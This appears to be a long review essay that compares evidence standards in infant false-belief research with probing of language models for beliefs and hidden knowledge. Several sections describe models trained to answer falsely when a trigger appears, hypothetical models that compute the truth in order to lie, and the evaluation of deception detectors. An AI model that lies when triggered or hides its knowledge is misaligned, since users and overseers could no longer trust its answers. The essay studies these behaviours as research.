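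Their results support both sides. Probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest and the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe that detected only literal truth would fail that last test because of how the statements were labelled. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

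Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones. But they acknowledge that a probe with thousands of weights can also succeed by adding several specific detectors together. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their datasets worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Joint training shows that one set of weights can serve many tasks, but it doesn't show that the model has a single representation of truth.

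The choice of layer can create disagreement too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes from the 4th to the 10th layer were almost perfect on these sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. Probes for arithmetic succeeded only in later layers, so a comparison at a single early layer could find that a truth probe works for facts but not for arithmetic.

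### Probes, self-ratings and behaviour

Agreement between two probes is weaker evidence than agreement between a probe and a different kind of measure, because both probes read the same hidden states. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared probes, behaviour and self-ratings in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. It studied states such as wellbeing and interest, not truth, and whether models have such states is a separate question. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns.

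The probes agreed well with the models' behaviour but poorly with their self-ratings. When the researchers pushed a model's hidden states along a probe's direction, a second model judged which reply was meant to be happier or more interested, with a median accuracy of 82%. However, a rise of one standard deviation in the probe's score during a reply was associated with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the self-rating. For wellbeing, interest and focus, the probe scores fell over the conversation while the self-ratings rose.

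The ratings agreed better with probe scores taken after the question, at 0.09 to 0.33. Asking the question had moved the scores by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Southgate and colleagues suspected that the question has a similar effect on three-year-olds, but nobody can measure a child's expectation just before the question to check this.

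A good measure should also agree less with measures of other things. Here a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A more sensitive test found that ratings were somewhat more associated with their own probes than with the others, but a self-rating of happiness evidently measures little that is specific to happiness.

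### Bad measures or several abilities

When measures disagree, either some of them are poor or they measure different abilities. To tell which, researchers first have to check whether each measure gives consistent results.

Measures of the same ability in infants often disagree, so disagreement between them is weak evidence for separate abilities. It is still a problem for theories that say one basic ability underlies infants' performance on all the implicit tasks. Dörrenberg and colleagues point out that these include the theory that people have two systems for understanding minds, an early automatic one and a later flexible one. That theory can easily explain why looking doesn't predict answers, but not why looking doesn't predict helping. In Kulke's study of adults, scores on one task also didn't predict scores on another.

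A better study would give each infant the same task several times, balance which side is correct, and measure the task's reliability before comparing it with other tasks. If reliable measures still didn't correlate, separate abilities would be the better explanation, especially if the tasks formed sensible groups. For example, tasks that infants can pass by noticing who saw an event might correlate with each other but not with tasks that require tracking someone's false belief.

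Noise is a much less plausible explanation when probes disagree, because Ying and colleagues' probes all scored above 0.95 on new items from the datasets they were trained on. The probes may have failed on other datasets because the model has several truth-related signals, or because each probe learned a quirk of its dataset. After removing the general directions from the hidden states, the researchers could still train probes that worked on one kind of truth and were close to chance on the others. This result fits either explanation, particularly since a language model wrote most of the statements and may have left cues in them.

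Testing the probe on a second dataset about the same kind of truth, written independently and in a different style, would help to show what it had learned. A probe that had learned a quirk of the first dataset should fail on the second, while one that had found a signal specific to that kind of truth should succeed there and still fail on other kinds. The closest existing evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues, who found transfer between separately made sets of factual questions. This suggests a real signal specific to factual recall, but the signal may not be truth. If hidden states mainly reflect how strongly a model recalls something, as Cheang and colleagues argue, a probe would also transfer between sets of factual questions and fail on arithmetic.

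## What separates a belief from information that can be decoded

A signal can be reproducible, persist under every control and match other measures without being a belief. To tell "ba" from "pa", for instance, a listener's brain detects a gap of a few hundredths of a second between the speaker's lips opening and the voice starting. Understanding speech depends on the brain state that carries this information, but most people have no beliefs about such gaps. They can't report them, reason from them or plan around them. Philosophers call such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

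An infant who looks longer when a woman reaches for a box where she has no reason to think the toy is may have a belief about her, or only a subdoxastic state (one below the level of belief) that guides looking. A person who believes that a toy is in the green box can say so, fetch it, or infer that the yellow box is empty. Looking time is evidence of only one effect of the infant's state. Helping is better evidence because the infant has to plan an action, but choosing between two boxes still shows little flexibility. Brain recordings are also inconclusive, because an area that adults use to think about beliefs may respond in infants before it has the connections to language and planning that would make its activity part of a belief.

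It is also unclear what the infant attributes to the woman. Defenders of early competence think the infant attributes a belief to her, while Heyes thinks the infant need not attribute anything mental. Several accounts fall in between.

### Registration

In 2009 the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for understanding minds. One is flexible but slow, and develops over years with the help of language. The other is fast, takes little effort and is already present in infancy. In 2013 they described a "minimal theory of mind" that the fast system could use. It replaces belief with registration, a relation between a person, an object and a place. Someone registers a toy at the green box by encountering it there, and the registration lasts until they encounter the toy somewhere else.

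An infant who expects people to act on what they have registered will expect the woman to reach for the green box after the toy moves without her seeing. This resembles the rule that people search where they last saw a thing, but here the infant attributes a state to the woman that can help predict her other actions.

Unlike belief, registration relates a person to an object regardless of how the person thinks of it. If Oedipus registers Jocasta in the palace, he also registers his mother there, because they are the same woman. But he believes he is marrying Jocasta and doesn't believe he is marrying his mother. A child who can track only registrations should therefore understand another person's mistake about where an object is, but not a mistake about what it is.

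The evidence on this prediction is mixed. Low and Watts reported in 2013 that viewers' eye movements anticipated a mistake about location but not one about identity. That contrast depends on the location result, which may have come from the cues that Kulke's team later removed. But the 18-month-olds in the experiment with two toy penguins seemed to expect a woman to confuse one penguin with the other, which registration alone can't explain. If that result replicates, it is strong evidence against the limit.

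### Knowledge before belief

Phillips and other researchers propose that the simpler ability is an understanding of knowledge. Knowing and seeing are "factive" states, because nobody can know or see something that isn't so. If a toy is in the yellow box, a child can think that the woman knows it's there or that she doesn't, but can't think that she knows it's in the green box. Believing is non-factive, so to attribute a false belief, the child has to represent a version of the world that conflicts with the child's own.

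If infants understand only factive states, such as knowledge, experiments on knowledge should replicate better than experiments on false belief. Holland and Phillips (2020), in *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies*, compared original studies with direct replications in infants and adults. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.49 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications for non-factive tests, but only from 0.42 to 0.36 for factive tests.

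This support is weaker than it looks, because 15 of the 23 factive tests came from a single task for adults. In it, people count the dots they can see in a room with a cartoon figure, and they respond more slowly if the figure can see fewer dots than they can. The effect replicates well, but it is little evidence about infants. It may not depend on what the figure can see, since Santiesteban and colleagues found a similar effect in 2014 with an arrow in place of the figure.

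Holland and Phillips also report averages for each task, and two of the infant tasks included tests of both kinds:

| Task | Kind of test | Original | Replication | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking time | factive | 0.61 | 0.27 | 3 |
| Looking time | non-factive | 0.64 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Helping | factive | 0.38 | −0.25 | 5 |
| Helping | non-factive | 0.51 | 0.21 | 6 |

In both tasks, the factive results held up worse than the non-factive ones. There were very few tests, and the researchers left the helping task out of their main analysis because they had doubts about what it measures. Still, the overall advantage for factive tests evidently comes from the adult task. ManyBabies 2 directly tested the distinction between knowledge and ignorance and found the opposite of the predicted pattern in toddlers. Infants may still understand knowledge before belief, but the replications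 don't show it.

### Infants who misremember

Southgate, who ran the two-window experiment, proposed in 2020 that young infants don't keep track of two perspectives. On her "altercentric" account, they remember events better when they witness them with someone else. If a toy moves while the other person is away, the infant tends to remember it as being where that person last saw it. The infant would then expect the person to search there only because the infant also thinks the toy is there.

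Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, tested this with 97 infants aged about 9 months and 79 aged about 18 months. In their films, a woman watches an object go into one of two hiding places. A curtain comes down, the object moves to the other place, and the curtain rises. The object then reappears, either from where it really is or, impossibly, from where the woman last saw it. Infants' pupils widen when they are surprised, so the researchers compared pupil size between the two endings.

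The 9-month-olds' pupils widened by an average of 1.5% when the object came out of its real location and by 0.1% when it came out of the empty one, which is strong evidence for a difference (Bayes factor about 16). The infants seemed surprised to see the object come out of the place where it really was. The difference in pupil widening did not appear when the woman had watched the object move. The 18-month-olds looked mostly towards the object's real location before it reappeared. For part of the time after it reappeared, their pupils widened more when it had come out of the empty location.

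Two other findings are hard to reconcile with the account. In the films where the woman saw everything, the 9-month-olds should have remembered the object's location especially well, but their average pupil size didn't depend on where it reappeared. In a second set of films, where she reached for the object, infants' memory errors did not predict their expectations about her reach. Neither age group showed signs of expecting her to act on a false belief.

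The memory error also can't explain why 18-month-olds helped the mistaken man or why 25-month-olds looked at the correct window, because it had disappeared by 18 months. It fits the results from the seven-month-olds in Kovács and colleagues' experiment much better.

If the account is right about the 9-month-olds, though, a researcher could tell from an infant's pupils where the woman thinks the object is, even if the infant attributes no belief to her. The pupils would carry that information because her view has influenced the infant's memory. A successful probe of a language model could likewise detect information about a belief without detecting a representation of that belief.

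### Four conditions for a belief in a language model

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work with a language model because it can't receive a payout. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore suggest looking for beliefs in a model's internal states. They argue that being trained only to predict text doesn't rule out having beliefs, since evolution selected people for reproducing and they still came to track the truth because it was useful. They propose four conditions for belief, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

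Accuracy means that the true-or-false classifications decoded from the model's state should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers test this with settled facts that are common in training data. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained with contrast-consistent search failed this test, although their classifications of a statement and its negation were almost perfectly consistent.

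Coherence requires the verdicts to be consistent with one another and the same method to work on negations, rewordings and combinations of statements. Versions of Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed this test when the statements were negated. A state can therefore look accurate on a narrow set of sentences without being coherent, and one that looks coherent can still be inaccurate.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across topics. Researchers test this by applying a probe to a new topic without retraining it, and Azizian and colleagues' probes mostly failed. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each topic might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a topic where the answers were unknown. Better methods could also reveal a uniformity that simple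 probes miss.

A model uses a state if it draws on that state to compute its output in the way one would draw on a belief. A probe alone can't test whether it does.

### Why decoding does not show use

Take an invented hidden state with two numbers, h = (x, y). The number y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The number x is the same but with some random noise added. Suppose the model's logit margin for answering "true" is

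m = x.

Because y has no noise, a probe trained on this state will learn to read it and will be right every time. But y has no effect on m, so the probe is reading information about truth that the model doesn't use to produce its answers.

Researchers test which information a model uses by changing its hidden states and observing the effect on its output. They can remove a component of the state, add a chosen list of numbers to it (steering), or copy part of it from a run on one text into a run on another (an interchange).

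These experiments can mislead in both directions. The invented model uses the copy of the truth in x, so steering it by adding 5 to y has no effect. Failure to steer a model along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Adding 5 to x makes the model answer "true" to nearly everything, but the same would happen if x had nothing to do with truth and only made the word "true" more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better test, in which the researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and changes the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If that state is a belief, the model should now choose the newspaper. It would be hard to explain this choice by saying that the change only made one particular word more likely,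 especially if similar changes had suitable effects on many other decisions.

### The model's beliefs and a character's beliefs

Whether a model has beliefs is a different question from whether it represents someone else's beliefs. A reader of the Maxi story represents Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the cupboard without sharing it. The reader also represents that, in the story, the chocolate is in the drawer, without believing that the drawer exists.

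*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) treats a model's representation of what is true in a story as the model's own belief. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" was true in the story and whether Noor believed it. But what is true in a story is not necessarily what the model believes about the world, so the experiment is better evidence of how a model keeps track of a story than of what the model believes.

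The researchers probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They could decode what was true in the story from many heads. They could not decode what the character believed from most heads, but they could from some in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy. They then steered the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about beliefs, and did the same with DeepSeek-7B. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions each model answered correctly, and the percentage of stories for which it was right both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

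| Steering | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 31 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 33 | 32 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 30 | 29 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 49 | 41 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character believes it but it is false" | 66 | 58 | 74 | 38 |

Probes could decode what the character believed, but steering towards that belief had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal about what was true may have masked it. The model may also use a different copy of the information, as in the invented example. Either way, decoding the character's belief did not show that the probe's direction affected the answer.

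Steering with the direction that combined the two perspectives did change the answers. For Mistral this was a real improvement, although its accuracy when the character had seen the change fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek got both versions right in hardly any more stories than before, so steering mainly changed which questions it got wrong. The rise from 47% to 74% on false-belief questions would have looked like better understanding if it had been reported on its own.

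The direction found with questions about belief also raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about what a mistaken character would do, from 30% to 40%. The gain is modest, but it matters because beliefs are supposed to guide action. Other evidence suggests these representations are fragile. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to a prompt disturbed a model's representation of a character's belief much more than its representation of the facts.

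### How models answer questions about a character

Later studies traced more of the computation. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. In one experiment, the answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the answer to another story was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the other story into the run on the original.

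When they copied it from a late layer, the model output "tea", as expected. When they copied it from the middle layers, the model output "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer for both stories. The middle layers apparently encoded something like "the first drink", and later layers used it to look up the word. The result held consistently across 80 pairs of stories. It is much more informative than a successful probe because the researchers had predicted an answer that simple copying could not produce.

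But nobody in these main stories has a false belief. Each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, in which case the right answer is "unknown". In Phillips's terms, the stories test a factive ability. The prompt also included the statement that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, which is close to the rule for registration. Prakash and colleagues did test false beliefs in a smaller set of experiments with stories like Noor's. They found similar steps in similar layers, but the relevant information lay in different parts of the hidden state. A probe built for one set of stories might therefore fail on the other, which is a problem for uniformity.

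Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked which part of the computation separates belief from fact. Their models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In these tests, the researchers varied the order of the sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour, and always mentioned two colours so that it could not succeed by copying the only one. On a harder task about nested beliefs, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text contained one colour, but only 28% when it contained two.

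In three models of about 7 billion parameters, a small part of the hidden state controlled the answer about Anna's belief. Copying it from a story with a different colour changed the answer to that colour. The same part changed answers about the real cup almost as effectively, at 89% to 95% of its full effect, so it stored a colour without marking whether the colour was believed or real.

When the model reached the question, a different part of its hidden state determined which of the two colours it reported. Copying that part from another story could switch the answer from what Anna believed to what was true, without bringing in the other story's colour. This is better evidence that the model distinguishes belief from fact. Steele and colleagues warn that a method which searches for a part of the state that changes the answer may find one the model doesn't normally use. They therefore tested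 on new items, compared the results with those from random parts of the state, and checked that removing the part they had found disrupted the model's ordinary answers. They take no position on whether any of these states is a belief.

*Mechanist* (2026) makes a similar distinction between world knowledge, personal belief and attributed belief. It reports attention heads that specialise in these and confirms the heads' effects by removing them.

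Even a mechanism that separates Anna's view from the facts may not be specific to beliefs. A photograph of chocolate in a cupboard, like a belief, goes out of date when somebody moves the chocolate. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name.

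In a model with 14 billion parameters, many of the same attention heads responded in all three tasks when a representation no longer matched the current state of things. For each task, the researchers calculated the average difference in these heads between cases where the two matched and cases where they didn't. They then added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs, and measured how far the margin moved towards the other answer compared with steering in a random direction:

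| Source of the direction | Effect on belief questions (logits) |
|---|---|
| False beliefs | 20.9 |
| Outdated photographs | 23.2 |
| Python lists | 15.6 |

The photograph direction worked at least as well as the belief direction. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the heads, the effect was below 1 in size. The overlap was weaker on Python questions, where the belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the effect of the Python direction.

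People seem to separate false-belief tasks from outdated-photograph tasks more sharply than the model does. Bloom and German noted that older autistic children pass only the photograph test, and a region of the adult brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The model may still represent beliefs, because a general mechanism can contribute to representing them, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has belief-specific mechanisms. But success on false-belief stories isn't enough to show that it treats beliefs as anything more than out-of-date records.

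The stories in these experiments concern where things are, what they contain or what colour they are, so a model could answer many of the questions using only a record of what each character last encountered. A story about identity would be a harder test. Suppose Anna sees a red cup in the kitchen and doesn't know that it is the birthday present her brother has bought her. A model that represents her belief should attribute to her the belief that the cup is in the kitchen, but not the belief that her present is there.

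### A thermometer, a lookup table and an ignored answer

Simple systems help to show what each of the four conditions adds:

| System | Accurate | Coherent | Uniform | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | yes | hardly | one subject only | no |
| Lookup table of true and false statements | yes | for the statements it lists | yes | yes |
| Model that computes the truth but ignores it | yes | possibly | possibly | no |
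| Model that computes the truth in order to lie | yes | possibly | possibly | yes |

A person can read the temperature from a thermometer and infer that the room is colder than yesterday, but the person makes that inference, not the thermometer. Similarly, a powerful probe can compute something from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't compute. If the thermometer were connected to a heater, it would meet a weak requirement that a system use its information, because changing the reading would change the heating. It still wouldn't have a belief in any interesting sense, because the reading would only control the heater.

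The lookup table is a more serious challenge. A program could answer questions from a list of a thousand statements marked true or false. Its answers would be accurate, and changing a mark would change the answer. It would fail on combinations that aren't in the list, and there are 499,500 ways to join two of the statements with "and". Even if someone added those, the table couldn't draw conclusions. If its owner changed "Paris is in France" to false, "The Eiffel Tower is in France" would stay marked true, whereas a person who changed their mind about Paris would have to reconsider the tower. The four conditions test for this ability only if "use" includes inference, as it probably should.

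A model that computes the right answer but never uses it has no belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. It could still have hidden knowledge under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a probe rank answers better than the model's outputs do. The two accounts are compatible because they define different things. But the word "knowledge" makes it easy to forget that the information might not affect anything the model does.

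The lying model would also give wrong answers while a probe found the right ones. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deceptive system benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does. A researcher could tell the two models apart by switching the internal verdict from true to false. The lying model should then change its answer, while the model that doesn't use its verdict should answer as before. The researcher would have to check more than one kind of output, since a verdict that doesn't affect a one-word answer might still affect a later explanation or decision.

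The model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions is different from both, because information related to validity affected its margin but never changed its answer. To learn whether the verdict the probe decoded was responsible, researchers would have to change that part of the hidden state and see whether the margin moved.

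## Which standards carry over from infants to language models

An eye tracker records behaviour, such as an infant's glance at a window. A probe is more like a brain scan, because it examines hidden states, which are part of the computation that leads to behaviour. Some researchers have looked for false-belief understanding in infants' brain activity, and the weaknesses of their evidence resemble those of probes more closely than the weaknesses of the looking studies do.

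### Brain activity in infants

Southgate and Vernetti (2014), in *Belief-based action prediction in preverbal infants*, recorded electrical activity over the areas of six-month-olds' brains that control movement. These areas also become active when people expect somebody else to act. The infants' brain activity suggested that they expected a woman to reach for a box when she falsely believed that a ball was in it, but not when she falsely believed that the ball was not there. The researchers had first checked the method on adults.

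In 2018, Daniel Hyde and colleagues showed seven-month-olds videos of a woman searching for a hidden object. They recorded the infants' brain activity with near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures changes in the brain's oxygen supply from the way light scatters. They had already used this method on adults watching the same videos. They focused on the temporo-parietal junction, a region that responds when adults think about other people's beliefs. In the infants, this region responded more when the woman's belief was false than when it was true, and other regions did not, according to Neuroscience News' *Study Adds New Evidence that Infants Track Others' Mental States*.

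Cognition and Culture's *What does the infant brain tell us about human Theory of Mind?* takes this as support for the idea that activity in the region is "the neural signature of false-belief attribution". Hyde was more cautious, telling the University of Illinois News Bureau that the findings don't suggest infants have a fully developed theory of mind in their first year.

Concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is going on is called reverse inference. How far the activity should change our minds depends on how often it occurs without that process:

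odds after seeing the activity = odds before × (chance of the activity with the process ÷ chance of the activity without it).

Suppose we start with even odds that people in an experiment are tracking a false belief, and the region responds in 90% of experiments in which they are. If it also responds in 60% of experiments in which they aren't, then seeing it respond raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If it responds in just 10% of those other experiments, the probability rises to 90%. The 90% response rate is the same in both cases, so a study that establishes only that rate tells us little about whether a response means people are tracking a false belief.

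The second figure may well be high. A pooled analysis in the brain-map archive NeuroVault (2016) found that false-belief tasks and tasks that make people redirect their attention activate overlapping areas of the temporo-parietal junction. An infant who is merely surprised by something in the video might redirect attention too. By 2015 there were at least nine theories of how the brain handles other people's minds (compared in Schurz and Perner, 2015, *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*). Near-infrared spectroscopy also has low spatial resolution, which limits what researchers can say about which part of the brain responded (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

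Another explanation is that the region detects a clash between one's own view and someone else's. Eliane Deschrijver argued for this after reviewing 51 imaging studies, according to Neuroscience News' *Autism May Not Be Tied to Mindblindness*. *Processing False Beliefs in Preschool Children and Adults* reports that the difference in Hyde's study appeared only when the object moved and the woman's belief became false, which fits this explanation. Unlike the attention explanation, this one would help defenders of early competence, since an infant can't detect a clash with the woman's belief without representing it in some form.

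Southgate and Vernetti's measure of motor activity has a similar problem. *Predictive action tracking without motor experience in 8-month-old infants* cites evidence that the motor system helps people predict many kinds of event, including how objects move. The activity may therefore show that infants expected something to happen. Showing that they expected it because of the woman's belief requires comparing the two situations, with the same controls as a looking study.

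*Longer looking to agent with false belief* notes that neither study reported supporting behavioural evidence, and suggests that only neural methods may be able to detect how such young infants process false beliefs. This is a claim of hidden knowledge in the same sense as the claims about language models. More recordings of the same kind could show that the activity is reliable, but they could not show what it means.

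Likewise, a probe's high AUROC is weak evidence that a model represents truth unless we also know how often a probe would score as high if the model represented only something correlated with truth, such as how strongly it recalls an answer.

### Where the two cases differ

Researchers can do three things with a language model that they can't do with an infant: rerun it as often as they like, change its hidden states, and retrain a copy so that they know in advance when it will answer falsely.

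But a probe can go wrong in a way that an eye tracker can't, because it is trained on labels that mark the answer the researcher considers correct. Training a probe with thousands of weights is a search for any cue that predicts those labels. Cues in a film can also draw an infant's gaze to the right place by accident, but somebody has to put them there, and a short film can contain only so many.

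Hidden knowledge is also more plausible in models than in young children because training can reward a model for giving answers that conflict with information it has learned. Nothing quite like this happens to three-year-olds, who get no reward for saying that Maxi will look in the drawer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. Two of these models often gave false answers about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally gave correct ones, so the training had not removed the information.

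Even before anyone trains a probe, it is plausible that a model with this history holds knowledge its answers don't show. But a probe isn't necessarily the best way to find that knowledge. When the researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate, the censored model judged nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes did worse than this on the larger model and about as well on the smaller one.

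### Models trained to answer falsely

Both groups of brain researchers used adults to show what a positive result looks like. Language models have no adult counterpart, so researchers who study them have to build their own positive controls.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight models on 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, a prompt with Bob required the models to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. For example, 23 + 14 = 47 counted as true and 23 + 14 = 37 as false.

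They trained their probes only on prompts with Alice. In those prompts the true answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to detect either. Prompts with Bob separate the two, much as version B of Southgate and colleagues' film separated the woman's belief from the ball's last location. To make the test harder, the researchers also trained probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured success as

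share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained to predict the wrong answers scored 0.53, which set the floor, and one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87, which set the ceiling. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

Probes of the middle layers generally followed the truth, while some probes of later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues also tested probes with random weights, reversing any that ranked the training examples backwards. Some of these did reasonably well, so a moderately good score is not impressive by itself. Some methods were sensitive to the wording of the prompts. When the researchers varied it for one model, the share recovered by contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero,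 while the share recovered by the best labelled method fell only from 87% to 83%.

This is good evidence that the truth can remain readable in a model's hidden states while its output is wrong, but it is weaker evidence about belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such models with animals. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but it need not be trying to make a predator believe anything. A poker player who bluffs is trying to make an opponent believe something, and would act differently if the opponent seemed suspicious. A model trained to give wrong answers in response to a name is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector for it works.

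Later models have the same problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes four models from a collection called Liars' Bench that were trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a man's first name, an evening time or a formal greeting. Cooney surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that they believed anything different from what they said.

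Some of Cooney's own models were trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. To check for the belief, the researchers gave the models tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of two base models behaved as though it had the intended belief in 78% of such cases, and the older in 60%. This is much better evidence of belief than a wrong answer after a trigger word. But Cooney acknowledges that researchers can confirm that a model believes something it denies only if the belief is visible in some setting, so they can build positive controls only for beliefs that are already detectable somewhere.

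### What infant research recommends

Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, proposes that methods from developmental psychology can help researchers understand the representations behind a model's behaviour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar case in a 2025 lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

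The essay recommends that researchers watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test other explanations, vary the materials, look for the mechanism, separate competence from performance, and learn from errors and negative results. One of its examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's expressions to tell when to stop. The horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

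Pfungst's control, which was to use questioners who didn't know the answer, is hard to apply to probes because researchers normally train and test them on questions whose answers they know. The probe can then pick up any difference between the true statements people choose to include and the false ones they make up, as the horse picked up cues from the questioner's face. The closest equivalent is to test the probe on questions that other people wrote and whose answers nobody who built the probe knew.

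Mitchell's other main example is a 2007 experiment in which infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill over one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it had been helped. When they changed which puppet's scene included the bouncing, infants preferred the puppet in that scene. The first group objected to details of the new films, and in 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, and that its conferences tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

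The ManyBabies consortium ran that large study, and McMillan and colleagues report that it could not show whether the original claim was wrong or the method was poor. They discuss it under the second of their three lessons, that larger samples don't fix a weak measure. The first lesson is that variation between infants and laboratories can be informative and not just noise. The third is that methods carry cultural assumptions. For example, in an earlier ManyBabies project, infants in 67 laboratories heard recordings of people talking to babies in North American English, and infants growing up with that kind of English showed the strongest preference for speech addressed to babies over speech addressed to adults.

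All three lessons apply to models with small changes. An average over five models can hide a probe's failure in one of them, and a prompt format that suits one family of models may disadvantage another. But the lesson about large samples matters most, because questions are so easy to generate. Ten thousand more from the same template will narrow the confidence interval around a probe's score without clarifying what the probe detects.

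### Eight requirements

The infant studies suggest most of the following requirements for a claim that a model has hidden knowledge. Some need changes before they fit.

1. Fix the analysis before seeing the test results. Schuwerk and colleagues' result depended on which toddlers they excluded. The requirement carries over, but preregistration is weaker protection here, because a researcher can try hundreds of probes in private before registering a plan. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten versions of their training instructions and every layer, which is not unusual. It is safer if someone else keeps the test questions. Mallen and colleagues chose layers by a fixed rule, taking the earliest whose AUROC on the training task was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best was 0.90, the rule accepted 0.88. Publishing the code helps too. A well-known probe reportedly caught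 at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms, until Cooney found an error in how the released code set the cut-off. The corrected figure was 73.2%.

2. Use fresh materials. Toddlers often passed version A of the two-window film and failed version B. For models, fresh materials means new questions, new wordings and other models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes, reports that one trained on bare factual statements can struggle when the same model is chatting with a user.

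3. Give the outputs the same chance as the probe. Psychologists could only make the question easier. With models, the comparison can be much fairer if a predictor that uses only outputs learns from the same labelled examples as the probe.

4. Rule out simpler causes. Kulke's team found that an actress's turn of the head may have produced the one anticipatory-looking result that had replicated. This requirement transfers unchanged.

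5. Include positive and negative controls. Kampis and colleagues could not interpret their null result because their positive control had failed. For models, the positive control has to be built and its beliefs checked. A negative control is easier, since a researcher can ask about things the model could not have learned.

6. Look for agreement between different kinds of measure. Infants' scores on looking and helping tasks mostly failed to correlate. For models, at least one of the measures should be of behaviour, so that the agreement is not just between two probes.

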